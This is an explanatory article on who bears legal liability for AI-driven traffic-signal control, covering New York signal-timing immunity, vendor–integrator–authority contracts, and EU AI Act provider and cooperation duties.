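Road authorities are often protected from liability for the timing of traffic signals. In *Weiss v. Fote* (1960), people injured in a crash in Buffalo argued that the city had left too little time between one street's green light and the next. New York's highest court ruled for the city because its officials had studied and approved the timing. The court said a jury shouldn't second-guess such a plan unless the study was inadequate or the plan had no reasonable basis. It added that a city must keep reviewing its plan in light of how it works in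 practice.

Other states have their own versions of this immunity. It is unclear how a court would apply the New York rule to a learned policy. Officials can study a fixed plan second by second, but they approve a learned policy without seeing the millions of decisions it will later make. If they tested only average vehicle delay, an injured pedestrian could argue that nobody had studied the danger to people on foot. The duty to keep reviewing the plan is also harder to meet when the supplier can change the software overnight.

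### Who is responsible under the contract?

A signal project typically involves a vendor that develops the learned module, an integrator that connects it to the controllers, and a road authority that operates the junctions. They agree by contract who pays whom when something goes wrong, but the contract can't remove an injured person's rights under the EU directive. A manufacturer that pays compensation may therefore have to recover the money from the others. It can, however, agree not to recover it from a small software company whose component was defective.

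The AI Act places most duties on the "provider", usually the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. Others can become the provider without meaning to. An integrator does if it sells a high-risk system under its own brand or substantially modifies it, and a road authority does if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. The city that wrote a script to carry out every recommendation from its signal optimiser could have become the optimiser's provider, assuming the city is a critical entity.

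The original vendor then has to cooperate with the new provider. Since the 2026 amendment, this includes sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving access for testing. But the vendor owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. A city that overlooked that restriction would have to fulfil all of a provider's duties without a right to the information it needed to do so.

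The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with suppliers of its components, setting out what information and technical help they will give. Most free and open-source components are exempt. The Legal 500 reports that breaking the rules on cooperation or written agreements can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

A road authority can require its supplier to comply with the high-risk rules without waiting for a regulator to decide that the software is high-risk. According to the Commission's draft, critical entities can put this requirement in their purchasing documents without revealing their status, and other organisations may choose to do the same. A small town willing to pay for them could therefore ask for the same risk assessment and logs as a capital city.

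The contract's specification may matter more than its liability clauses. If a vendor hired to cut average vehicle delay by 10% does so by making people on side streets and at crossings wait much longer, it has still delivered what the authority ordered and can expect payment. If the authority later wants shorter waits, it may have to pay for a new version. A contract that also set a maximum wait, and required the vendor to report the longest waits after each update, would make the vendor responsible for excessive waits from the start.
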